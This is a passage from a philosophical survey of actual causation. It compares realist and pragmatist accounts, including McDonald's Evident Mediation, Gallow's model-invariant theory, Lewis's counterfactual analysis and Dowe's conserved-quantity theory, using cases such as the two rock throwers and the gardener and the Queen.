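Strevens answered that this works only if adding variables to a set never removes a cause. Otherwise a poor choice of variables could establish a false causal claim that a better set could not overturn. In his example, an experimenter gets people to drink more bottled water by feeding them salty food, which also damages their hearts. Strevens argued that if the only variables are water and heart disease, the salty food counts as an intervention on water, and water counts as a cause of heart disease. Adding a variable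 for hardened arteries shows that salt affects the heart by another path, so the salty food no longer counts as an intervention and water no longer counts as a cause.

McCain replies that the salty food was never a proper intervention on water, because such an intervention must affect heart disease only through water. The salty food fails this test even in a set of variables with just salt, water and heart disease. If the experimenter locked people in a room with salty food and a fixed amount of water, changing the amount of salt would still change how much heart disease they developed. In Strevens's more elaborate version, salty food sometimes leads people to drink red wine, which cancels the harm. McCain answers in the same way, by fixing the water and keeping people off the wine.

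This seems right about the examples, because a modeller can't turn a bad experiment into a good one by leaving salt off the list of variables. But it means that one must sometimes look beyond the listed variables to tell whether something is an intervention. Strevens doubted that a definition that relies on such wider causal facts removes the relativity. McCain thinks the definition needs only facts about variables that someone could add to the set, and that using those facts does not bring in an unrelativised notion of causation.

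Statham (2018), in *Woodward and Variable Relativity*, agrees with McCain that Strevens's objection fails, but argues that without further restrictions Woodward's account counts too many things as causes. Woodward wants to avoid saying that X causes Y in some background conditions and not in others. But if making a difference in any conditions is enough, nearly anything may cause nearly anything else. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) instead defends Woodward's original definition, and says his theory has the pragmatic goal of defining causal concepts that help people reason about how they could manipulate things.

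Even if McCain is right about contributing causes, his result does not extend to actual causation. Billy's throw is a contributing cause in both the three-variable and the five-variable model, because it would make a difference if Suzy's rock were out of the way. Actual causation requires more than this, and adding the variables for the hits removes Billy's throw from the actual causes. Realists who say that one apt model is enough therefore need a further reason to exclude the smaller model.

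### Accuracy, values and variables

The least controversial condition on an apt model is accuracy. The values the modeller takes as given must be the actual ones, and the counterfactuals that follow from the equations must be true. The equation BS = max(ST, BT) is accurate because both children have perfect aim. If Billy had poor aim, the equation would wrongly imply that the bottle would shatter if he alone threw. Without the accuracy condition, requiring only one apt model would be far too weak, since someone could write an equation that makes a sneeze in another town a cause of the shattering.

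The values of a variable must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that it always has exactly one of them. H, the single variable representing whose rock hits the bottle, breaks both rules. It is less clear when the values are exhaustive. McDonald asks whether a variable for the colour of a bell pepper must have a value for every colour in the visible spectrum, or only for the colours that peppers can be (purple, green, yellow, orange and red). The answer depends on what counts as possible.

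Different variables must represent distinct things. This excludes logically related pairs, like Martha's saying "hello" and her saying it loudly, as well as wholes and their parts. For example, a table's being made of wood does not cause its left half to be made of wood.

McDonald shows with a railway example that distinctness, too, depends on what is possible. Someone pulls a lever that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one, and both tracks lead to the station. A model could have one variable for whether there is a train on the left-hand track and another for the right-hand track. If we hold the left-hand track empty, as it actually was, then without the lever pull there would have been no train on either track and none would have arrived. Pulling the lever is therefore a cause of the arrival in this model. Most people would deny this, because the train would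 have arrived either way. If there can be only one train, the two variables are not distinct, since a train on one track rules out a train on the other. The model should instead have a single variable for which track the train takes, and pulling the lever is no longer a cause. But if there could have been a second train, the original variables are distinct. McDonald concludes that even accuracy is relative to a specification of background possibilities.

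Some authors also restrict the properties that variables may represent. Everyone alive today has the property of being such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 BC. In a model with one variable for whether McDonald has this property and another for whether Plato grieved, her having it would be a cause of Plato's grief. A rule that allows only intrinsic properties would exclude this model, but it would also exclude the property of being a widow, and becoming a widow when Socrates died could well have made Xanthippe sad. McDonald thinks a ban on contrived properties would fit causal judgment better, though it would be vaguer.

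### McDonald's essential structure condition

All of these conditions allow the three-variable model of Suzy and Billy. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer add that an apt model must include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald objects that this requirement relies on causal intuition unless someone explains which structure is essential, and she proposes her own explanation.

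McDonald says that a variable W added to a model mediates between X and Z if X appears in the equation for W and W appears in the equation for Z. W fully mediates if X drops out of the equation for Z, and partially mediates if X stays in. If Suzy throws alone, a variable for whether her rock hits fully mediates between her throw and the shattering, because her throw affects the bottle only through the hit.

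Now add BH, whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle, to the three-variable model in which both children throw:

- BH = min(BT, 1 − ST)
- BS = max(ST, BH)

ST appears in both equations, so BH partially mediates between Suzy's throw and the shattering. McDonald's condition, Evident Mediation, requires an apt model to include every event that would partially mediate between two of its variables if we added it alone, provided that the model stays accurate. The three-variable model omits BH, so it is not apt. Adding BH is enough to satisfy the condition, because the fifth variable, which represents whether Suzy's rock hits, would fully mediate.

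McDonald imposes the condition because partially mediating variables reveal a kind of dependence that a smaller model conceals. The shattering depends on Suzy's throw only if we hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit, and whether Billy's rock hits depends in turn on whether Suzy throws. Recipes for handling pre-emption work by holding such variables fixed, so they can go wrong if the model leaves one out.

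Realists now have a reason to include Billy's hit that doesn't depend on anyone's interest in whose rock shattered the bottle. The condition also excludes the model with only Suzy's throw and the shattering, because Billy's hit would partially mediate there too. Without these two small models, "some" and "all" now give the same results for the throws. Suzy's is a cause, Billy's is not, and neither is the pair.

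McDonald's main example is a king's coffee. An assassin decides not to poison it, but a bodyguard has already put in an antidote, and the king survives. In a model with variables for the poison, the antidote and the king's survival, the equations have the same form as those for two rocks that hit a bottle together. A recipe that counts each throw as a cause must also count the antidote as a cause of the king's survival, although there was no poison for it to counteract. The leading response is to add information about which events are normal. McDonald wants to avoid this because some norms, such as who may take pens from a department office, plainly depend on people. Evident Mediation instead requires a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. In this larger model the antidote is not a cause, because it can help the king only by neutralising poison and there is none.

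One worry is that the condition requires too many variables. A cue ball knocks the 8-ball into a pocket only if nothing blocks it and it does not explode or dissolve on the way. McDonald replies that a model of the shot need not include these possibilities. If nothing nearby could block the ball, it would go unblocked whether or not anyone struck it, so a variable for blocking would not mediate between the strike and the outcome. But if the model already has a variable for whether a blocking device is present, the condition does require one for whether the ball is blocked. A modeller can therefore use the condition to decide what to add to an existing list of variables, but not to decide which list to start with.

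It may also be hard to know whether a model satisfies the condition. McDonald admits that people have to judge this partly by whether the model matches their causal intuitions, but she says that what makes the condition hold doesn't involve intuitions. This distinction answers the charge of circularity, but relying on intuitions to judge models makes the definition less useful for correcting those intuitions. Anyone whose intuition conflicts with the definition can suspect that the model is missing a variable, although McDonald thinks they must then say which one.

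### The gardener and the Queen

A gardener has promised to water a plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. It would have lived if either he or the Queen had watered it. Let G be 1 if the gardener waters the plant, Q be 1 if the Queen does, and P be 1 if the plant lives. The equation is P = max(G, Q), and all three variables are in fact 0. Both failures to water the plant pass the but-for test. They also play the same role in the equation, so no recipe can distinguish them without further information. Yet most people would say that the gardener's failure caused the plant's death and the Queen's did not.

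This model is accurate, and its values and variables meet the other conditions. McDonald does not intend Evident Mediation to help with omissions. Requiring all apt models to agree does not help either. The plant would have lived if the Queen had watered it, so the same dependence appears in every accurate model with variables for her watering and the plant's survival.

The usual remedy is to allow only serious possibilities into a model. If the Queen's watering the plant is not a serious possibility, no apt model has a value for it, so her failure to water it is not a cause. Hitchcock included this condition in his 2001 definition, which excludes possibilities "that we consider to be too remote". His other two requirements are that a model imply no false counterfactuals and that it represent no dependence between events that are not distinct. He called those two objective and this one pragmatic.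 His definition therefore refers to what we consider too remote, though not to a particular model. Hitchcock points out that a later theory of Lewis's has the same feature, because it depends on what would have happened under "not-too-distant" alterations of the cause.

McDonald says that a realist who keeps the condition must supply a standard of seriousness wholly independent of minds and language. A standard based on probability seems to misclassify some cases. Suppose the gardener has taken his wages for years and never watered anything. He may be no more likely than the Queen to water the plant, but people would still say that his failure to water it killed it. A neighbour who waters plants all along the street might easily have watered this one, yet people would hesitate to call her failure a cause if she had no duty to water it. The gardener's promise seems to matter more than the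 probabilities. It is a fact about the world that he made the promise, but a standard that counts his watering as serious because he ought to have done it makes causation depend on norms.

Another answer, which McDonald attributes to Hitchcock, is to give up realism about actual causation but keep it for the underlying causal structure, in which the plant's survival depends on both the gardener and the Queen. This protects most of what scientists need from causal models. But anyone who accepts this answer agrees with the pragmatist about whether the Queen's failure caused the plant to die.

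A realist can also drop the condition and accept that the Queen's failure to water the plant was a cause of its death, along with the same failure by an enormous number of other people. On this view, saying so sounds odd because people mention only the causes that interest them, as the four experts did after the traffic accident. This position is consistent and keeps interests out of the facts about causation.

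But remote possibilities also matter in cases that don't involve omissions. If every remote possibility counts, so does the possibility of a second train on the line, and then pulling the lever caused the train to arrive. A realist who accepts the Queen's failure as a cause must therefore either accept pulling the lever as a cause too, or find a reason that doesn't depend on our interests to hold the number of trains at one.

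## The realist reply that verdicts should survive a change of model

A realist would not have to choose between "some" and "all" if every suitable model gave the same verdict. One model would then be enough to show whether something was a cause. J. Dmitri Gallow developed a theory with this aim in *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (2018) and published a revised version, *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation*, in 2021.

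Under Gallow's requirement, Model Invariance, if two correct models both contain the variables C and E, then C = c caused E = e in one if and only if it did so in the other. "Correct" here means roughly what other authors mean by "apt", so the requirement has little force until someone specifies which models are correct. Gallow begins with two principles for getting from a correct model to a smaller correct one, rather than with a full definition of correctness.

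### Removing inessential variables

Whether a match lights depends on whether someone strikes it and whether there is oxygen. If the room has oxygen, a modeller can replace the oxygen variable with its actual value, which leaves a simpler equation on which the match lights exactly when someone strikes it. In a room without oxygen, the same replacement would leave an equation on which the match never lights, wrongly implying that striking a match has no influence on whether it lights.

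Gallow therefore requires every equation in a correct model to be surjective, meaning that it can produce every value of the variable on its left. An exogenous variable (one whose value the modeller takes as given) is inessential if every equation remains surjective when the variable is replaced by its actual value. Exogenous Reduction is the principle that removing an inessential exogenous variable from a correct model leaves a correct model.

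Endogenous Reduction makes the same claim about variables that have equations of their own. A model can be right about a light switch and its light while omitting the current and hot filament that connect them. A variable's parents are the variables in its equation, and its children are the variables whose equations contain it. An intermediate variable is interpolated if it has one parent and at most one child, and the parent is not also a parent of that child. One removes it by replacing it with the right-hand side of its own equation. It is inessential if every equation can still produce all its values afterwards.

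Gallow's examples are networks of neurons, but one of them has the same structure as the easier version of the rock story, in which Billy doesn't throw because he sees Suzy throw. Let A be 1 if Billy is ready to throw, B if he throws, C if Suzy throws, D if her rock hits the bottle and E if the bottle shatters. In fact A = C = 1. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the equations are:

- B := A ∧ ¬C
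- D := C
- E := B ∨ D

So Billy does not throw, Suzy's rock hits, and the bottle shatters. B has two parents, so one cannot remove it straight away. But A is inessential. Replacing it with 1 leaves B := ¬C, which can still produce both values. B now has a single parent, C, and a single child, E, and C does not appear in the equation for E. Replacing B with ¬C leaves only two equations:

- D := C
- E := ¬C ∨ D

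In words, the bottle shatters if Suzy does not throw or if her rock hits it. This sounds odd but is true, because Billy will throw if she doesn't.

In the full model, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition makes Suzy's throw a cause, because if we hold B at 0 and set C to 0, then D is 0 and the bottle survives. The reduced model has no B to hold fixed, and holding D fixed does not help, because E is 1 whenever C is 0. Her throw is therefore not a cause in that model. The two older versions of the definition give the same result, because they also require a possible situation in which Suzy doesn't throw and the bottle survives.

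McDonald's Evident Mediation condition does not exclude the reduced model, because B would fully mediate between Suzy's throw and the shattering. A realist who requires causation in only one apt model can still appeal to the full model. But a realist who uses the Halpern–Pearl definition and requires all apt models to agree must conclude that Suzy's throw did not cause the shattering.

### Causation as weakened production

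Gallow's own theory starts from production, an unbroken chain of happenings in which each brings about the next. He defines production using default values, which represent normal or inertial states, and deviant values, which represent departures from them. He accepts that such a theory is incomplete without an independent account of which values are default. In the rock story, let 0 be the default value of every variable.

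He also needs a test for a single link in a chain. The test uses only the effect's own equation. The effect locally depends on a suspected cause if changing that cause changes the effect while the effect's other parents keep their actual values. C = c produces E = e if there is a path from C to E on which every variable has a deviant value and each variable after C locally depends on the one before it.

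In the full model, Suzy's hit (D) locally depends on her throw (C), because D := C. The shattering (E) locally depends on her hit, because E := B ∨ D and B = 0, so changing D from 1 to 0 makes E = 0. Her throw therefore produces the shattering. The reduced model keeps D := C, but the equation for the shattering becomes E := ¬C ∨ D. Holding C at 1 and changing D to 0 again makes E = 0, so her throw produces the shattering in this model too.

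The test succeeds in the reduced model because it never requires a situation in which Suzy does not throw and the bottle survives. It sets C to 0 when checking the link from C to D, but leaves C at 1 when checking the link from D to E. The test also does not make Billy's readiness a cause in the full model, because as long as C is 1, B is 0 whatever the value of A, so the chain from A breaks at its first link.

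However, production also varies with the model. In an example from *How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow 2023), Dalton disables a museum alarm that would have stopped James from stealing the jewels. In a model with a variable for the alarm, Dalton's action does not produce the theft, because the alarm's silence is a default value and so leaves a gap in the chain. But the alarm variable is inessential, and in a model without it the theft happens if and only if Dalton acts, so his action does produce the theft.

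To get the same verdict in both models, Gallow allows some variables in the middle of a path to have default values. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, set out the published version of the theory, which uses networks of paths. For a single path it comes to this. Each variable has a contrast, an alternative value with which to compare its actual one, and the path is causal if:

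- Changing each variable to its contrast would, by the local test, change the next variable on the path to its contrast.
- The cause and the effect both have deviant values, with contrasts that are more default.
- Wherever another route leaves the path at one variable and rejoins it at another, both of those variables have deviant values with more default contrasts.

The condition on contrasts deals with a case in which a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left. The bite causes him to use his left hand rather than his right, but the taxi stops because he uses his left hand rather than not hailing it at all. The contrasts don't match, so the bite is not a cause of the taxi's stopping.

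The other two conditions deal with threats that cancel themselves. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, jumps aside and survives. The equations for this story can have exactly the same form as those for the rock throwers, but nobody thinks the boulder caused the hiker to survive. If survival is a default state, one condition rules out the boulder as a cause, because the path from the boulder to survival ends in a default value rather than a deviant one. Suppose the hiker phones home that evening. The phone call is deviant, but the paths from the boulder's threat and the jump meet at the hiker's survival, so the last condition rules out the boulder as a cause of the call.

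Suzy's throw satisfies all three conditions in both models. Gallow proves that removing an inessential variable never changes his theory's verdict, as long as the variable is neither the cause nor the effect in question.

Invariance also connects cases that seem quite different. Suppose a guard moves in and tackles an attacker, so another guard who was ready to step in holds back. Removing the inessential variables from this story and the boulder story leaves the same two equations. On any theory that satisfies Gallow's principles, then, the guard's move kept the victim unharmed if and only if the boulder's fall kept the hiker unharmed. Gallow concludes that neither did, because he finds the verdict on the boulder clearer.

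### The objections of Andreas and Günther

Andreas and Günther consider Gallow's theory the strongest rival to their own, but they see a problem with how it handles the railway lever. Once A is removed, the equations for the rock throwers are B := ¬C, D := C and E := B ∨ D. The same equations describe the railway if C is pulling the lever, B is the train taking the left-hand track, D is the train taking the right-hand track and E is the train arriving. Only the default values can then distinguish Suzy's throw, which is a cause, from pulling the lever, which seems not to be a cause of the train's arrival.

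If pulling the lever is deviant, Gallow's theory implies that it is a cause of the arrival. If it is not deviant, the theory implies that it causes nothing, not even the train's taking the right-hand track. Andreas and Günther find both results hard to accept. They add a case in which one setting is plainly the normal one. A tunnel closes, so Paula drives over a mountain pass instead. She would have crossed the mountains anyway, yet the theory implies that the closure is a cause of her crossing.

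Prevention raises a different problem because effects must be deviant. Dalton therefore does not cause the alarm's silence, though he does cause the theft that the silence made possible. Gallow sees the appeal of the idea that longer causal paths consist of shorter ones, and suggests that a reader who shares it could also count C as a cause of E whenever E would not have happened without C. The resulting theory is still model-invariant, because ordinary counterfactual dependence also survives the removal of inessential variables.

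This reply leaves the realist with two model-invariant theories that disagree about whether Dalton caused the silence, so the realist cannot use invariance to choose between them. The theories also disagree about the gardener and the Queen. If breaking a promise is deviant and the Queen's inaction is default, the original theory counts only the gardener's failure as a cause of the plant's death, while the more generous theory also counts the Queen's.

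Andreas and Günther also ask why Gallow describes causation as the uninterrupted transmission of deviancy when his causal paths can pass through default values. Such paths may indeed make the description inaccurate. Andreas and Günther suspect that he allows them in order to keep people like Dalton among the causes, but the 2018 draft gives another reason. Gallow requires the causal relation to be invariant, and the stricter relation changes when one removes a variable such as the alarm.

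Andreas and Günther propose to close the gaps by making deviancy relative to what someone would expect before learning whether the cause and effect occurred. The alarm's silence would then be deviant, since one would expect an alarm to sound during a burglary. This might repair the theory, but a realist would have to explain how facts about causation could depend on expectations and still be mind-independent.

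### Gallow's change of mind

Gallow has since given up part of Model Invariance. In *How to Trace a Causal Process*, he rejects the principle that removing an interpolated variable never changes the verdict, because it implies the same verdict for two very different stories.

In one story, Fozzie Bear and Crazy Harry each have a switch that can point left or right. The two win a million dollars if the switches match, but an explosion burns the money if the switches don't match. The switches start out mismatched. Fozzie flips his to win the money. Harry wants the explosion, so he flips his too, and the money burns. Harry would not have flipped his switch if Fozzie hadn't. In a model where F and H are 1 if Fozzie and Harry flip their switches and 0 if they don't, H := F, and the money burns exactly when F = H.

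In the other story, Kermit flips a switch that activates a bomb. If he had not flipped it, Miss Piggy would have activated another bomb. The money burns if exactly one bomb is active, and it does burn. Let F represent whether Kermit flips the switch, H whether his bomb is active, and P whether Miss Piggy's bomb is active. Then H := F, P := ¬F, and the money burns exactly when H and P differ. P is interpolated, and replacing it with ¬F gives the model of Fozzie and Harry. The two models also have matching default values.

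Yet Kermit seems to have caused the money to burn, and Fozzie does not. Gallow argues that people are not merely responding to what the two intended, because the judgments stay the same if Kermit mistakenly thinks he is saving the money or Fozzie mistakenly thinks he is destroying it.

His new theory gives rules for tracing consequences forward from a cause. One must include every deviant consequence but may leave out default ones. Anything further along must depend on all the included changes to its parents taken together. If one includes a default consequence, one must trace everything that follows from it until the paths meet again. In Kermit's case, one may leave out Miss Piggy's inactive bomb and trace a process from his flip through his own bomb to the fire. In the other story, the process includes both Fozzie's flip and Harry's. The money would have burned if neither flip had happened,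 so the process stops before the fire.

Surprisingly, these rules give different results for Suzy's throw in the two models. In the full model, one may leave out Billy's not throwing, and the process reaches the shattering. In the reduced model, C and D are both parents of E and both belong to the process. Changing both to 0 leaves E at 1, so the process stops.

| Theory | Is C = 1 a cause in the full model? | Is C = 1 a cause in the reduced model? |
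|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | Yes | No |
| Gallow's model-invariant theory | Yes | Yes |
| Gallow's later tracing rules | Yes | No |

The later theory therefore no longer gives the result that distinguished the model-invariant theory from the Halpern–Pearl definition in this example. It does better on prevention, since it now counts Dalton as a cause of the alarm's silence as well as the theft, and the guard's move as a cause of the victim's remaining unharmed. It also allows a lever's position to cause the train to take one track without causing the train to arrive.

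Gallow does show a weaker result, that adding an interpolated variable, or a variable without parents, never removes a cause, though adding an interpolated variable may reveal a new one. Strevens had demanded a property of this kind from Woodward, and it makes the later theory fit well with the view that one apt model is enough to establish causation. On that view, the full model establishes that Suzy's throw was a cause, even though the reduced model fails to show it.

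But the guarantee does not cover every added variable. In another of Gallow's examples, Filipa flips a switch so that current will flow to a light through the left wire instead of the right. The light would have come on either way, and Gallow denies that the switch's position caused it to. He treats the act of flipping a switch as deviant, but he does not treat either position of this switch as more default than the other.

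Suppose a model has variables for Filipa's flip, the current in each wire and the light, but none for the switch's position. The rules let one leave out the idle right wire and trace a process from the flip through the left wire to the light, so the flip is a cause. If a variable for the position is added, its change is a default consequence, so a process traced through it must include both wires. That process never reaches the light, so the flip is no longer a cause. The new variable has two children, so it is not interpolated and the guarantee does not cover it. To avoid making the verdict relative to the choice of model, a realist would have to show that the smaller model was incorrect.

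### What makes a model correct

The same demand applies to the model that caused the original trouble. Removing D from the full model of the rock throwers turns the equation for the shattering into E := B ∨ C. Replacing B with A ∧ ¬C then gives E := A ∨ C, which has the same symmetrical form as the three-variable model of Suzy and Billy. So if the model is correct, any recipe that satisfies Model Invariance and counts Suzy's throw as a cause must also count Billy's readiness as one.

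The reduction principles do not permit removing B, which has two parents, but that does not show that the resulting model is incorrect. Gallow objects that A and C have the same role in the model although only C is a cause. Here he judges the model by the verdict it was supposed to deliver, as Halpern did when he preferred the larger model. Gallow also objects that, according to the model, A and C determine E along paths that do not cross, whereas Suzy's throw blocks the path from Billy's readiness.

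The appeal to paths is better for a realist because it does not mention actual causation. McDonald's condition excludes the model for a similar reason, since B would partially mediate between C and E. But a critic could reply that the equation E := A ∨ C correctly predicts the result of every intervention on A and C and implies nothing about paths. A model can omit B without implying that Billy's throw is independent of Suzy's, just as a model can omit D without implying that Suzy's rock misses the bottle.

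A general account of when equations are correct might settle this. In *A Theory of Structural Determination*, Gallow rejects the common view that equations are correct when the counterfactuals they represent are true. He argues that this view does not guarantee modularity, the property that one can intervene on a variable while the other equations still hold. On his own account, some variables determine another if their values are sufficient for its value within a certain region of possible situations.

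His example is a digital scale. The force on the scale determines the number it displays, as long as the scale is properly zeroed and nothing else is on it. Lifting someone off the scale makes it read 0, but this isn't an intervention on the display, because it relies on the equation that an intervention would override. Resetting the zero point is an intervention on the display, and it doesn't change the force. Putting a dead five-pound rat on the scale changes the equation.

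This account lets the realist say what equations describe without mentioning anyone's purposes. But it does not clearly exclude the equation E := A ∨ C. In the situations the rock story allows, Billy's readiness and Suzy's throw are each sufficient for the shattering, and one can intervene on either without disturbing the other. The realist must also say what determines which possible situations are relevant.

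The reduction principles also do not cover a change in the values of a variable. Andreas and Günther illustrate this with the case of the major and the sergeant. If each officer's variable has only two values, the two orders play the same role in the corporal's equation, and Gallow's theory cannot identify the major's order as the cause. Gallow therefore lets each officer order an advance, order the corporal to stay put, or do nothing. Changing the major's order to "stay put" then changes what the corporal does, while changing the sergeant's does not.

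Andreas and Günther object that the original story includes no order to stay put, and they ask how Gallow decides which possibilities to include. Gallow could answer that the rule about rank makes no sense unless orders can conflict, as Halpern and Hitchcock argued. But a variable with two values and a variable with three are different variables, so Model Invariance does not require the two models to agree. A theory could satisfy Model Invariance and still give different verdicts on the sergeant depending on which possible orders the model includes.

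## Realist theories that do without causal models

Model Invariance left open which variables a correct model contains and which values they can take. A realist might avoid both questions with a theory that doesn't use variables. Lewis's *Causation* (1973) offered such a theory long before philosophers took up causal models. It uses events (such as battles, strolls and impacts) and possible worlds (complete ways things could have been).

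According to Lewis, "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds when some possible world where A and C are both true is more similar to ours than any world where A is true and C is false. On his theory, chains of dependence connect causes to their effects, and he uses such counterfactuals to define each link. The theory doesn't require a list of variables, because each world already includes everything that happens in it.

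### Causes and "the" cause

People often speak of "the" cause of an event, as if it had only one. Lewis observes that they may single out a cause because it is abnormal, someone could have controlled it, they think it good or bad, or they just want to talk about it. He sets such selection aside as "invidious discrimination" and asks only what makes something one of the causes.

This division lets a realist accept much of what pragmatists observe, such as the experts' different answers about the traffic accident, because interests affect only which causes people mention. Lewis later allowed absences to be causes, so in his view the Queen's failure to water the plant is as much a cause of its death as the gardener's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this sounds wrong only because the Queen is irrelevant in most conversations.

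The encyclopedia also describes a case that is harder to handle in this way. Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop with nothing, but she would have been just as ill if she had paid for the cake. Lewis says that we suppose an event absent by imagining it cut cleanly out of history, with nothing like it in its place. Suzy then has no cake, so the theft is a cause of her illness. A defender of Lewis can add that the theft is worth mentioning to someone who wonders whether shoplifters get what they deserve, but not to her doctor. Yet a person who compares stealing the cake with paying for it is considering a different alternative, not choosing which of several causes to mention. Lewis needs a reason to say that this alternative is the wrong one.

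Lewis also leaves open how to weigh the many respects in which worlds can be similar. He accepts that the vagueness of similarity "does infect causation" and says that no correct analysis can deny it. Vagueness alone does not make causation depend on our interests. But Lewis says that people can communicate about similarity because their shared expectations about the weights are often definite enough. This suggests that speakers help to set the weights.

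The case of the two rocks was harder for Lewis to handle, since no chain of dependences links Suzy's throw to the shattering. In 1986 he cautiously proposed a remedy. If the same throw, flight and impact occurred under the same laws but without Billy, the shattering would depend on Suzy's throw. The actual process from her throw to the shattering is intrinsically the same, so Lewis says that the actual shattering "quasi-depends" on her throw. Billy's throw starts no process that ends in a shattering. But the remedy seems to fail in the case of the major and the sergeant. The sergeant's order may reach the soldiers just as it would if the major were silent, in which case their advance quasi-depends on both orders.

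In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) revised his theory again. On this version, one event influences another if a range of slight alterations to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second occurred. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have shattered a little differently, but a lighter rock from Billy would have changed nothing. If Billy had thrown much earlier, however, his rock would have arrived first. Lewis can deny that Billy's throw influenced the shattering only by dismissing this alteration as too distant. So even without variables, he has to decide which alternatives to a throw count, much as a modeller does when choosing the values of a variable.

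### Physical connections

Other realists define causation by the physical process that connects a cause to its effect. The philosopher Wesley Salmon first proposed that a causal process is one that can transmit a mark. He imagined a rotating spotlight in the centre of a circular building. If someone puts a red filter in the beam, the light stays red all the way to the wall. If someone instead holds the filter at the wall, the moving spot turns red there but is white again as soon as it moves on. The beam is therefore a causal process and the moving spot is not.

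Nancy Cartwright found a problem with this test. Suppose that an instant before the spot reaches the filter at the wall, someone fits a red lens to the spotlight. The spot now turns red at the filter and stays red, as if it had transmitted a mark. To exclude such cases, Salmon had to require that the spot would have stayed white without the filter, which brought in the counterfactuals he wanted to avoid. In *Causality without Counterfactuals* (1994), he therefore gave up the mark criterion and adopted a modified version of Phil Dowe's theory, which uses conserved quantities such as mass-energy, momentum and electric charge.

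Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, states the theory in two definitions:

- A causal process is a world-line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity. (A world-line is an object's path through space and time.)
- Two objects interact causally when their world-lines cross and they exchange some conserved quantity.

One event causes another only if a set of such processes and interactions links them. Suzy's rock carries momentum to the bottle and passes some of it to the glass. Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle stood and exchanges nothing with the bottle. These facts are the same whether or not a model includes the hits.

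However, two events can easily be connected in this way. The sound of Billy's throw also reaches the bottle and pushes very slightly on the glass. Salmon discusses a similar case, in which a baseball and a nitrogen molecule strike a window at almost the same time. He wants to avoid counterfactuals, so rather than say that the window would have survived without the baseball, he compares momentum before and after the collision. The baseball's momentum is roughly enough to account for that of the flying glass, and the molecule's is far too small. The same calculation would exclude the sound of Billy's throw.

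Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, argues that neither Salmon's first theory nor the conserved-quantity theory gives a new account of what causation is. He thinks the first collapses into a counterfactual theory and the second into an earlier physicalist theory by David Fair. Even if he is right about the second, this does little harm to realism, because Fair's theory also defines causation by physical quantities, which don't depend on our interests.

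### Omissions and prevention

The gardener who fails to water the plant passes no momentum or energy to it by failing to do so, and neither does the Queen. On Dowe's theory, neither of them causes its death. He accepts this result for all absences, but he says that they can stand in a related relation, which he calls quasi-causation:

- Not throwing a rock quasi-causes a window not to break if throwing it would have caused the window to break.
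- Blowing up a terrorist's van prevents an attack if it interferes with a process that would otherwise have caused the attack.
- Failing to blow up the van quasi-causes the attack if some process caused the attack and blowing up the van would have prevented it by interfering with that process.

In each case, quasi-causation is essentially the possibility of genuine causation.

On Dowe's theory, many familiar causes are quasi-causes. Someone who holds a victim's head under water prevents her from getting oxygen, so strictly speaking he does not cause her death. Dowe suggests that smoking might be similar if it leads to heart disease by blocking a process that keeps diseased cells in check. He replies that people often cannot tell causation from quasi-causation and seldom need to, because both are useful for planning, evidence and explanation. When people feel sure that the drowning is causation,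 he says, we should take them to mean that it is either causation or quasi-causation.

Dowe can also explain why people treat some omissions differently from others. They may blame someone for a terrorist attack if he knew about the plot and didn't report it, but not if he simply wasn't in the pub where he would have overheard it. Dowe attributes such differences to factors like knowledge and negligence, which any theory of causation can appeal to.

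This protects the definition of causation, but it means that much of what people ordinarily call causation is a relation defined by counterfactuals, which brings back the problem of pre-emption. In the earlier example, a fielder catches a ball in front of a wall that would otherwise have stopped it, so the catch does not meet Dowe's condition for preventing the window from breaking. He offers the condition only as sufficient, because there are other kinds of prevention, so it remains open whether the catch prevented the breakage. Facts about momentum don't settle the question, because the fielder stops the ball whether or not the catch counts as prevention.

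### Causation in law and morality

Whether omissions can be causes matters to lawyers, who must decide how to treat people who let harm happen. Michael Moore, a philosopher of criminal law, treats causation as fundamental to legal and moral responsibility in *Causation and Responsibility*. He holds that causation is a natural relation that the law finds in the world rather than creates, and he denies that absences can be causes. People may still be responsible for their omissions, because harm can depend counterfactually on what they failed to do, but Moore thinks causing a harm is morally worse than allowing it.

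He illustrates this with an Alabama case of 1894. The Skeltons were about to attack Ross, and Judge Tally stopped a telegram that would have warned Ross. The Skeltons then shot Ross dead. In *Four Friendly Critics* (2012), Moore holds that Tally was less responsible for the death than the Skeltons were, because he only prevented something that would have prevented it, which philosophers call double prevention. Moore adds that if Tally had sent the warning himself and then cancelled it, he would have been no more responsible than anyone else who could have saved Ross and did nothing.

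Jonathan Schaffer objected that beheading is also double prevention, since it kills by stopping the blood that would have kept the brain alive. If double prevention is not causation, an executioner does not cause the death of the person he beheads. Moore replies that beheadings do cause deaths, although some other double preventions do not cause their outcomes. He says the difference depends on how close the state that the double preventer brings about is to the harm, or to the state that causes the harm. He has no precise account of closeness, but takes some comfort that Lewis and Thomas Nagel also relied on vague notions.

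Judging closeness by how much blame someone seems to deserve is more damaging for Moore, because causation would then depend partly on the moral judgments that he uses it to justify. In *Causation and Responsibility*, a chapter that shares its main title with Moore's book, Wright also objects that Moore relies heavily on supposedly common intuitions. Those intuitions often treat omissions as causes, and so does the law.

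### Causation and statistical research

Researchers who study whether smoking causes cancer look for patterns of correlation across many people, and seldom trace physical processes from particular cigarettes to particular tumours. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, asks what causation must be like for this method to work.

In Papineau's main example, weight and anxiety are uncorrelated with each other, but each is correlated with hypertension. If researchers have not overlooked a common cause, they can infer that weight and anxiety both affect hypertension. Papineau once thought that causation was nothing more than such patterns of correlation. He now rejects that view because a cause can have opposing effects that cancel out. Birth control pills might directly raise the risk of thrombosis while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, which also carries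 a risk of thrombosis. If the two effects balanced exactly, the pills would cause thrombosis in some women without being correlated with it.

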